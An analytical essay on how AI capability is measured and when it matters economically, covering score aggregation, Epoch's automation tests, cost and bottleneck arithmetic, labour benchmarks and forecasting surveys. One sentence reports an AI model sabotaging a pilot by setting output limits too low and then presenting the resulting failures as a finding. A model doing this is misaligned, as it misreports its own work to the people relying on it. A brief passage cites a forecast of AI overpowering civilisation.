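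Zero on this scale means a model earned no points for any of the ten abilities, and 100 means it meets the standard on all of them. One percentage point is a tenth of one ability. These points are easier to interpret than ECI points, but they don't necessarily represent equal gains, because nobody has shown that a tenth of mathematics is as difficult or as valuable as a tenth of hearing. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that researchers have done 57% of the work of reaching AGI.

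GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Each ability's score is capped, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have raised its score. The cap is reasonable for a test of whether a model meets a human standard, but it means the score can't measure how far a model exceeds that standard. The zero for memory is more worrying because a model could in principle get 90% and still forget everything its employer taught it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead for this reason.

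### Three abilities and several ways to combine them

The rule for combining ability scores can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose a tester measures three abilities and sets the human reference at 100 on each. System A scores 180, 140 and 40, and system B scores 105 on all three.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three, which gives A 120 and B 105. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root. For A this is

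(180 × 140 × 40)^(1/3) = 1,008,000^(1/3) ≈ 100.3

and for B it is 105. The table adds three other rules, including a cap like the one in the AGI score.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 120 | 105 | A |
| Geometric mean | 100.3 | 105 | B |
| Minimum | 40 | 105 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, each score capped at 100 | 80 | 100 | B |
| Maximum | 180 | 105 | A |

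The arithmetic mean suits work that consists of separate tasks, where more output on one makes up for less on another. If a translation agency handles three kinds of document in equal amounts and charges by the page, A will earn the agency more than B.

The geometric mean is a closer match for telephone sales because the stages multiply. Sales equal the number of calls, times the share of people who stay on the line, times the share of those who buy. If the three scores measure these quantities relative to a human, A's low share of buyers cancels almost all of its advantage in the first two stages, and it sells 1.8 × 1.4 × 0.4 = 1.008 times as much as the human. B sells 1.05³ = 1.158 times as much.

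The minimum is the sensible rule for a pilot, who has to take off, navigate and land, because brilliant navigation doesn't make up for bad landings. The maximum suits a search for a mathematical proof when a computer can check every attempt, because one success is enough and failures do little harm. The capped mean suits a checklist of requirements where exceeding a requirement adds no value.

Most jobs mix these patterns. The value of a lawyer's research on separate questions roughly adds up, but missing one filing deadline can lose the whole case. An employer who can give each task to whichever worker does it best has less reason to care about A's weakness in the third ability, because a person can do that work. Together, A and a human would score 180, 140 and 100 if nothing were lost in handing work back and forth.

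These results also depend on the choice of reference. The tester set the human at 100, but could have set system A at 100 instead. A would then score 100 on everything, and B would score about 58, 75 and 263. Although the performances are the same, B would now lead on the arithmetic mean, with 132, which had put A first, and A would lead on the minimum, which had put B first. Only the geometric mean keeps its ranking, with B about 5% ahead whichever reference is used.

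The geometric mean needs a scale with a real zero, so it is not always the safest choice. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI, adding 100 to every score doesn't change what the scores mean. But the geometric means would become about 211 for A and 205 for B, which puts A first. The geometric mean is therefore unsuitable for combining ECI values from different fields. It would also be zero for GPT-5's ten ability scores, because the memory score is zero.

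### Uneven progress and specialised humans

The rule for combining scores also determines when an AI counts as human-level. Suppose that an AI starts at 40 on three skills, with the human reference at 100, and improves by 30, 20 and 10 points a year. After three years it scores 130, 100 and 70, so its arithmetic mean reaches 100. Its minimum reaches 100 after six years, when its other two scores are 220 and 160.

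Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if skills develop independently and at different rates, the first AI to have the full set of human skills will be far better than people at many of them. For example, an AI that reached human level in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic. Grace concluded that the term "human-level" is misleading because it suggests an AI that competes with people on an even footing. Most people would call an AI extremely superhuman if it were at least as skilled as a person in every way.

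How far such an AI would overshoot depends on how independent the skills are. If one kind of progress, such as larger models, raised every skill at about the same rate, an AI whose skills all started equally far below people's would pass people on all of them at about the same time. Progress so far looks much more like Grace's picture. Claude, with a mathematician guiding its approach, proved the Riemann hypothesis before any AI could reliably learn an office job over several months. If an AI is called human-level only once the last gap closes, it will probably have passed people in mathematics years earlier.

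In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that people are an even benchmark across tasks. They argue that evolution made humans good at a narrow range of tasks needed for survival, such as walking and planning, and that people seem general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so isn't very hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

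In the three-ability example, the human looks perfectly balanced because the tester set the human's score at 100 for every ability. With system A as the unit, the human scores 56, 71 and 250, which looks very uneven. "Jagged" is therefore a relative description, and it fits humans too when an AI is the reference. Still, people designed most jobs around human abilities, so an AI that lacks a common one will run into trouble even if that ability isn't inherently basic.

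Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite amounts of all three and can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true because they assume different conditions. The dispute matters little for claims about an AI's level, because people want solutions to almost none of those possible problems.

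The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that they do and can also take on tasks that humans can't do. It would be measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This would help in assessing a model that performs well but can't learn a job. However, someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and a system may learn some quickly and others slowly. Combining those speeds into one number would raise the same problem as combining the three abilities.

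Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones, because concentrating resources on a few tasks should work better than spreading them widely. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no structure to learn, so little follows from it about the tasks people want done. Astra and Fable 5.1 are general systems, and both do well at mathematics and software. If specialisation did increase, overall scores would become less informative, because the best systems would differ more in which tasks they do well.

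### The case for one number

Different abilities are closely related across AI models, so a model that does well on one hard benchmark usually does well on others. Without this relationship, a single score would be nearly useless. The ECI depends on this relationship because it uses one ability value per model to predict results on dozens of tests.

In Lee's figures, Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering were 6 points apart, and both were at least 34 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall 130. A model's rough overall level is therefore a much better guide to its results in either field than whether it is better at mathematics or at code. Some of the agreement between scores arises because the overall index and the two narrower ones can share benchmarks. Epoch can include only abilities that have benchmarks, so the common factor may be weaker for skills that lack them,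 such as learning a job.

One number also makes trends visible. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To see which forecast best, Epoch's researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the later results, and repeated the test with more data. They found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index).

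The trend in scores was best described with a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped once when these models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. An ordinary benchmark, which lasts one to three years, could not have shown this.

The shape of a trend depends on the unit. METR measures the time horizon in hours of human work, while Epoch measures the ECI in distances between models, so it is reassuring that the two agree. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields for which companies have trained their models hardest.

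The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that this is because companies haven't trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to be confident of detecting a change. The speed-up is real for the kinds of work that the ECI mostly measures, but may not extend to other kinds.

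### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work. In an early version, a researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own job, and the AI failed every task. *The Epoch Brief* for October describes a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

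*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

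The score is an arithmetic mean, but whether a task can be handed over to AI depends more on the requirement AI meets least well. A chart that meets nine of ten requirements but shows the wrong data is useless until somebody fixes it. Hong and colleagues add that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have met the easier requirements first.

The November round is a good test of the ECI because two of its six models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

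| Model | Round | ECI | Score on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

Between the rounds, OpenAI's model gained about 5 points on the index and nothing on Epoch's work, while Anthropic's gained 8 points on the index and 17 percentage points on Epoch's work. The rounds may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch changes the tasks as models improve, but this doesn't affect the comparison within November.

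Users noticed something similar. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, people with hard mathematical problems praise GPT-6.2 Astra, but many others complain that it misjudges what they want. Every, a company of about 30 people, tests models on its own work, and nobody there who tried Astra went back to it. Epoch's tasks require this kind of judgement. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

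The 17-point gap is still less certain than it looks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. A different sample of office work could then easily have produced a gap of 5 points or 30.

The gap does not refute the common factor. Suppose that scores on Epoch's work had a standard deviation of 25 points across all models, old and new, and a correlation of 0.9 with the ECI. The index would then predict the difference between an old model and a new one very well. But the part of each score it didn't predict would have a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 11 points, so two models with the same ECI would differ by 17 points or more in about a quarter of cases. An employer can sensibly use the ECI to draw up a shortlist, but would still need to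 try the models on the actual job.

A benchmark of different work could also favour the other model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 11 fields in which the very best work is valuable, but they call it bad at software engineering. Its largest improvement was in the alignment category, where Mowshowitz reports 37.6% for Astra and 9.3% for Fable 5.2, the previous best. If all 11 fields counted equally, that category alone would add 2.6 points to Astra's lead. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, and including them might change the ranking.

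Epoch's verdict on the models also depends on which humans it compares them with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee, so Epoch could truthfully report their work as either human-level or below human level.

The way Epoch selects tasks also helps explain why no model met the standard on any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, AI could take over most of Epoch's work and still fail every task in the test.

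## When a capability matters to the economy and society

Epoch AI partly automates its own chart-making, even though no model has met its employee standard on any task in its test. Organisations will evidently use an AI before it reaches human level. A capability's significance threshold is the point at which it changes what firms, institutions or people do, and this point can be far below or far above human level.

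"Human-level" is therefore best seen as a proxy for the thresholds people care about. These include the points at which AI can speed up AI research, transform the economy, or take power from people, and the point at which it deserves moral consideration. Treating them all as one event did little harm while they seemed decades away. As they get closer, the gaps between them matter more and the proxy gets worse.

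An AI's failure to match people at something is reassuring only if the AI would need that ability to do harm. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out that a dangerous AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian. An AI may also make up for a missing ability with another. When chess programs overtook the champions, the champions probably still judged positions better, but the programs won by searching far more moves. An AI with poor judgment about which ideas are promising might likewise do good research if it could easily test them all. Human-level ability seems hardly relevant to whether an AI deserves moral consideration, since most people already give some to animals.

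Human-level capability may also not be enough to have a large effect on the economy and society. An AI that does exactly what one researcher does, at the same speed and price, adds one researcher to a field of thousands. A larger effect would require something else, such as a lower price or a million copies.

If this argument is right, some AI systems should have large effects while they are still worse than people, and others should have little effect even when they match people.

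### When using an AI pays

The rule for when an AI saves working time, even though a person has to check its work and redo its failures, also applies to money. Let c be what the AI costs per attempt, v the cost of checking its work, h what a person would charge for the job, and p the AI's success rate. If the check catches every failure, using the AI has an expected cost of c + v + (1 − p)h, which is less than h when

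c + v < p × h

For a job that costs $100 by hand and an AI that costs $5 per attempt, the success rate at which the AI starts to pay depends on the check:

| Cost of the check | The AI pays if its success rate is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | 10% |
| $15 | 20% |
| $70 | 75% |
| $95 or more | never |

This rule doesn't depend on whether the AI matches a person. An AI that fails three times out of four is worth using if each check costs $15, but even a perfect AI isn't if each check costs $95, because the firm spends as much to confirm the AI's work as it would have spent to pay the person.

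The rule assumes that the person's work needs no check. If the firm would spend the same $70 reviewing a person's work, including work redone after an AI's failure, the success rate the AI needs falls from 75% to 44%. Distrust of AI therefore raises the threshold. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) describes data from the freelance platform Upwork showing that managers trusted people, working alone or with AI, more than AI alone, and that the gap was widening.

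Checks also miss things. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that people have to spend a lot of effort correcting. If a check catches a failure with probability q, and each missed failure costs L, the expected cost becomes

c + v + (1 − p) × (q × h + (1 − q) × L)

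Suppose an AI succeeds at the same $100 job 80% of the time, and each check of its work costs $15. With a perfect check, the expected cost is $40. If the check misses one failure in ten and each miss costs $5,000, the expected cost rises to $138, and the firm should use the person. The AI is cheaper only if a miss costs less than $3,100.

People make costly mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count them. If the person also made an undetected $5,000 error in 2% of jobs, the human route would cost $200 and the AI route $156. In this example, the AI route is cheaper only if the person's error rate is above about 0.9%, and few firms have measured that rate.

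### Chains and bottlenecks

Most work has more than one step. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An AI could therefore look excellent on each step and still fail four jobs in ten. To complete 95% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Checking each step makes the whole chain more reliable. If a person or program catches every failed step and the AI retries it once, the success rate per step rises to 99.75% and the rate for the whole chain to about 97.5%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, when the model may repeat the error that caused the first failure.

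Bottlenecks limit speed in a different way. Suppose that a report takes ten hours and an AI does eight hours' worth of the work instantly. The other two hours remain, so the report gets done at most five times faster. In general, if an AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − s).

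| Share of the work automated | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of work that AI does from 80% to 90% doubles the limit on the overall speedup, as does raising it from 98% to 99%. Much of the effect of automation can therefore arrive late, when the AI takes over the last few tasks. Similarly, in a chain of ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole chain from 60% to 90%.

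OpenAI's researchers already face this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. Tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' work, and computing power could become the next constraint. But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed process, and a firm that can suddenly run experiments for almost nothing may drop the planning meeting that used to decide which ones to run.

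### Large effects from mediocre work

AI-generated music shows that when output is easy to produce in volume, it can matter whatever its quality. Deezer, a streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer has had to label the tracks and keep them out of its recommendations.

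The 1–3% figure is only a rough measure of quality, because leaving tracks out of recommendations reduces their streams and much listening goes to music older than the generators. Still, the large number of uploads plainly doesn't depend on AI matching a good musician.

The cost rule explains why, once it is changed so that whoever uploads a track pays c and the platform pays v. If generating a track costs 10 cents and each accepted track brings in $5, generating tracks is profitable at any acceptance rate above 2%. At that rate, the platform examines 50 tracks for each one it accepts. If each examination costs $1, the platform spends $50 for every $5 the uploader receives. Cheap production can therefore overwhelm an institution even when the success rate is too low for any employer to accept.

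Scientific publishing has the same problem in a milder form. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some of the additional papers are surely good, and the cap applies to their authors too. But the moderators' difficulty comes from the number of papers, and would exist even if every one were slightly worse than the average paper of 2020.

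AI's effect on jobs is harder to judge. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, showing that US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. At that time, the best AI agents could still do fewer than one in six real freelance projects to a professional standard. The count of job cuts could be too low because it leaves out companies that don't mention AI, or too high because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming poor sales. It is only about 1% of all US layoffs over six months. Companies can also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon, so the effect on jobs can come before the capability.

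### The Remote Labor Index

An AI model can also match professionals on one set of tasks but do much worse than them on paid work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but it did as well as the professional on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, data analysis and sound effects. The projects have a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

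When the index appeared in October 2025, agents mostly failed in basic ways. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third were incomplete. Others had corrupt files, or a house that changed its design from one view to the next. Scores have since risen fast:

| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
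| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch report on the latest leaderboard. The next-best models were far behind, with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, says that the best score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Scores from the past year fit that rate, but two more doublings would take the best score above 100%.

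Part of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from larger budgets and the addition of a second agent, rather than from better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes make the scores more realistic, since paying customers would do the same.

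The budgets also allow a rough test of the cost rule. The average project cost $633. For a client who gave every project to Fable 5 in July, p × h would have been 0.158 × $633, or $100, which is less than a full $150 budget even if checking were free. At Fable 5.2's success rate, p × h is $261, which leaves $111 per project for checking if the budget is the same. Giving every project to the AI may therefore have gone from a loss to a profit between July and November, even though the AI still failed most of the time. For a project at the median price of $200, p × h is only $83 at Fable 5.2's rate, so the AI would have to finish well under budget. The calculation is crude, because many attempts cost less than the cap and the AI may succeed mainly on cheap projects. But it is closer to a client's decision than the index's measure of savings, which counts a failed project as saving nothing and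 ignores the money spent on the attempt.

Few clients would give agents every project. Agents did best on audio, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data, and worst on projects where many files had to fit together. Even in 2025, a client who needed only sound effects might have found an agent worth using.

Checking AI work still takes a lot of effort. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured block. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%.

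The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and anything that takes months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it together with GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, a freelance designer has to find out what the client wants, whereas the benchmark task provides a brief that already specifies it.

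### Adoption and profits

Surveys give a mixed picture of how widely businesses use AI and whether it affects their profits. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

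Outside work, people took up AI quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Models have matched professionals on many tasks for over a year, but most companies still see no effect on their profits. There are two different replies to a sceptic who points this out.

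The usual explanation for disappointing figures on use and profits is that adoption lags behind capability. Companies have to buy the system, connect it to their records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible when it fails. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners at first put them into buildings laid out for steam. The surveys also describe older models, because Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, too late to affect them. The lag explanation is plausible, but it could explain any disappointing figure, so its supporters should say how long a lag they expect. If daily use and profits have barely moved in three years, even though the models have become far better, lag alone will be a poor explanation.

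The other reply is that the usual statistics miss much of the change. Stanford HAI estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year, equivalent to about half a percent of US GDP. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay, so it never appears in a company's accounts. Work can also change while the number of jobs stays the same. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that 43.5% of the occupation-specific messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. A salesperson who explores a customer dataset without an analyst is still a salesperson in the employment statistics. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that Upwork projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours, so demand for freelancers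 can shift as well as fall.

OpenAI's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the company sells the product and a message about another occupation's task may be idle curiosity. The same is true of McKinsey's flat 37%, which counts companies that report any effect and so would not change if the effect at each of those companies doubled.

### Benchmarks against company records

Records from AI companies avoid much of the lag, because their researchers adopt new models immediately and know how to use them. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these records with the length of task that benchmark scores imply AI can complete 80% of the time. Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, while benchmarks imply roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. Google's figure is nine minutes, while benchmarks imply roughly six hours, 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew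 much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

Success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) help explain this. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those estimates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
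| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is a rough guide, especially at 80%, which is far from either point. But the October figure agrees with Naam's. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, so the 50% figure shows rapid progress, but the 80% figure, which measures the length of task they could do dependably, hardly changed.

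Two other things could account for much of the gap. First, METR times skilled outsiders, and people who already know the code can be 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how long its own researchers would take, the choice of humans could explain most of the difference at 50% success, where METR's best public figure is 27 hours. Naam allows for a factor of ten, which still leaves a three- or fourfold gap at 80%. Second, OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

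The rest of the gap is probably real. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark progress outpaces economic effects: benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by human performance, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. AI performance also varies between kinds of real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing software for running finished models.

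Agents can matter a great deal even if, as Naam rightly says, benchmark trends overstate how long they can work unsupervised. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A company competing for computing power would be unlikely to allow this if a 16-minute horizon made the agents useless. Under the cost rule, an agent that fails half the time is worth using when a researcher's time is very expensive and checking the agent's work is fairly quick.

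### Defining AI by its effects

Because parity predicts effects so poorly, some writers define advanced AI by its effects instead. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a narrower term, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), for AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

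These definitions don't require choosing which humans to compare AI with. They also allow for an AI that works in an unhuman way, or one that is excellent at research but bad at telling jokes. A government planning for mass unemployment cares about AI's effect on jobs, regardless of whether the AI can pass a test of spatial reasoning.

Nobody can confirm that an AI system is "transformative" until late. People in 1780 could see steam engines, but it took decades of economic data to show that growth had permanently changed. The label also depends on where and whether the system is used. The same system could transform one country and have almost no effect in another that banned it, so two people could agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

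PASTA is easier to confirm early because it concerns what an AI could do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. But the word "all" in its definition matters a great deal. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did 90% of research work could speed it up by at most ten times, while one that did everything would have no such limit. A tenfold acceleration would still be momentous, which may be why the *Taboo* post raises the possibility that PASTA sets the bar a bit too high.

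### Whether any milestone matters

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with a nuclear test, an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. AI affects the economy only as firms adopt it, which takes years or decades, and people may not agree that AGI had been built until long afterwards. Businesses and governments therefore have no particular action to take when a company announces that it has built AGI.

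For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both spoke of AGI as having arrived, but accountants and hospital managers did not immediately have to change how they worked.

Fully automated AI research is the best candidate for an exception. An AI company uses its own systems, so slow adoption by other firms doesn't hold it back. Better AI would also do better AI research, so each improvement could come sooner than the last. Once AI does every research task, the speed of human work no longer limits the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

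METR has some evidence that the loop has begun. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read the data wishfully. If AI alone had doubled the pace, Amdahl's law implies that it had removed at least half the time the old process took.

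But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, on which the forecast depends. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR also measured the pace with well-specified tests, and tests of this kind have overstated what agents can do in daily work.

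Full automation still appears to be some way off, based on OpenAI's records. In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Two months later, it reported that its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. The two statements are compatible because the intern works under human direction, while the 35% covers only tasks that agents finished without it. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, and the company's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

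Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for AGI as a general label but much less convincing for the automation of AI research. Automated research would still have to wait for computing power and for experiments that take weeks to run, and hospitals would still adopt the resulting systems slowly. But an AI doesn't have to spread through the economy to be dangerous, and the first people to see that AI research was about to be automated would be the staff of one or two companies, who currently decide how much of the evidence to publish.

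## Levels in forecasts, company safety thresholds and contracts

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some were asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined answer was 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the combined answer was 2116. Confusing levels like these does little harm in conversation, but it causes trouble when a forecast has to be judged right or wrong by a given date, or when a safety rule or contract has to set out when a company must act.

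### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles that require a human being, such as juror.

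| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task in dentistry better and more cheaply than dentists, they can presumably do dentistry, since fitting the tasks together is arguably one more task. Automating every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as likely as automating every task by then. Yet the researchers' forecast for automating every occupation was 69 years later than their forecast for every task. The 2016 survey had the same inconsistency. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey's 352 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task in about 45 years, but expected full automation of labour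 to take 122 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several candidates. One is that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who feared a war might have given later dates for occupations. The forecasts for early dates make this unlikely to be the main cause. If the chance for all tasks rises evenly from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it is about 30% in 2037, when the chance for all occupations is 10%. Disruption alone would explain that difference only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance that it would block AI by 2037.

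Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks", but that can't easily explain a date in the next century, because people in the same survey expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, so some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, and the survey can't rule that out.

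The order of the questions seems to me the likeliest culprit to test first, though the evidence for it is only indirect.

Before the question about all occupations, people gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a difficult case in mind when they answered the question about all occupations. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured most tasks rather than all of them.

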